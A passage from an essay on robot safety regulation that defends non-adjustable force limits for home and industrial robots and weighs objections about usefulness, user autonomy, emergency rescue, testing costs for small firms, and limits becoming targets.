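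European machinery law may not require any of this, because the EU regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment laws. It is unclear whether a humanoid counts as a household appliance. If it does, the ban on hazardous changes to settings and the conditions in point 1.2.5 don't apply to it, although other product safety rules do. Where the regulation does apply, it also forbids a machine with self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond its defined task and movement space, which is a suitable limit for a home.

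### Objections to the scheme

Some manufacturers will object that a floor like this makes robots useless. HSE acknowledges that, in general, rules that give everyone the same minimum protection can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, with costs out of proportion to the benefit. Limiting the floor to foreseeable contacts and setting it for a specific body part and tool both help avoid this. On the bracket bench, slowing the arm only where it could trap a hand recovers nearly all the time that a looser limit would save. A robot that still can't do its job while meeting the floor can work behind a fence.

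The woman with the robot arm on her wheelchair has a stronger complaint, because a floor that nobody may loosen overrules her choice about her own body when she is alone. It should do so only to prevent injuries that don't heal, since the harm would be permanent if we were wrong that she understood the risk and chose freely. Above the floor she should have a wide range of settings, including some that might bruise her. Mill would probably still object to the floor, and anyone who agrees with him would have to let her go below it when nobody else is in reach.

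If a bookcase falls on the child, the parents will want the humanoid to lift it with all its strength. The floor limits force against people, but a controller often can't tell whether it is pushing on a shelf or on the child underneath. A manufacturer that wants its robot to attempt such rescues should build and test a separate rescue mode, which an adult selects deliberately and controls by holding a button. The robot shouldn't drop its limits just because someone shouts "emergency", since a person trying to misuse it could do the same.

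More often, the person needs the robot to let go. The European Union regulation requires a machine's instructions to cover how to rescue people immediately and gently. If the designer has provided a way to release the brakes, someone can push back an arm that has trapped a hand without the robot exceeding a force limit. A robot that respects the floor may still, in rare cases, fail to save someone. Whoever sets the floor has to weigh that against the thousands of hours in which the robot could use the same strength by mistake.

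Small firms may find the testing too expensive. Part 2 of ISO 10218 alone is now more than 250 pages long, according to IBF Solutions. In the KEBA interview, one specialist expects that small and medium-sized robot suppliers will have to buy safety systems because they won't be able to develop their own. His company sells such systems, but his prediction is plausible.

Whether testing saves money depends mostly on how often the job changes. Testing three contact points and two body parts, estimated earlier at 5.2 hours, would cost 520 euros at 100 euros an hour. If the looser limit removes a one-second wait from a ten-second cycle, and the worker costs 30 euros an hour, it saves about 3 euros an hour. The test then pays for itself in roughly 22 eight-hour shifts. A workshop that changes its gripper every week would save only about 120 euros before it had to test again.

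That workshop can leave the limit at its default, which needs no new measurement as long as the integrator has assessed the tools and tasks it uses. A cheaper test would be welcome, but a firm's size doesn't change how much force its workers' hands can take. Manufacturers could help by testing common combinations of arm, gripper and load once and publishing the results, so that a small firm only has to check that its own setup matches.

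A floor can also become a target. If 140 newtons is legal, manufacturers may set every arm to 140 and stop looking for ways to make it gentler. This complaint is familiar from other industries, as is clear from the title of a paper by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. They note that industry uses the British framework widely, and that risks in its middle region are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. Under that rule, meeting the upper limit is never enough by itself.

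HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for sites with major chemical hazards, shows how a regulator might enforce this. Companies had to spend more for the same improvement as a risk came closer to the limit, up to a suggested maximum of ten times the value of the benefit. Inspectors could ask for more where children or elderly people were nearby.

Robots don't need such an elaborate calculation, because the deployer already has to record a reason for each looser value, and whoever signs the record can refuse any increase that the task doesn't require. If the bracket arm works well with a clamping limit of 90 newtons, the production manager can't justify raising it to 140.
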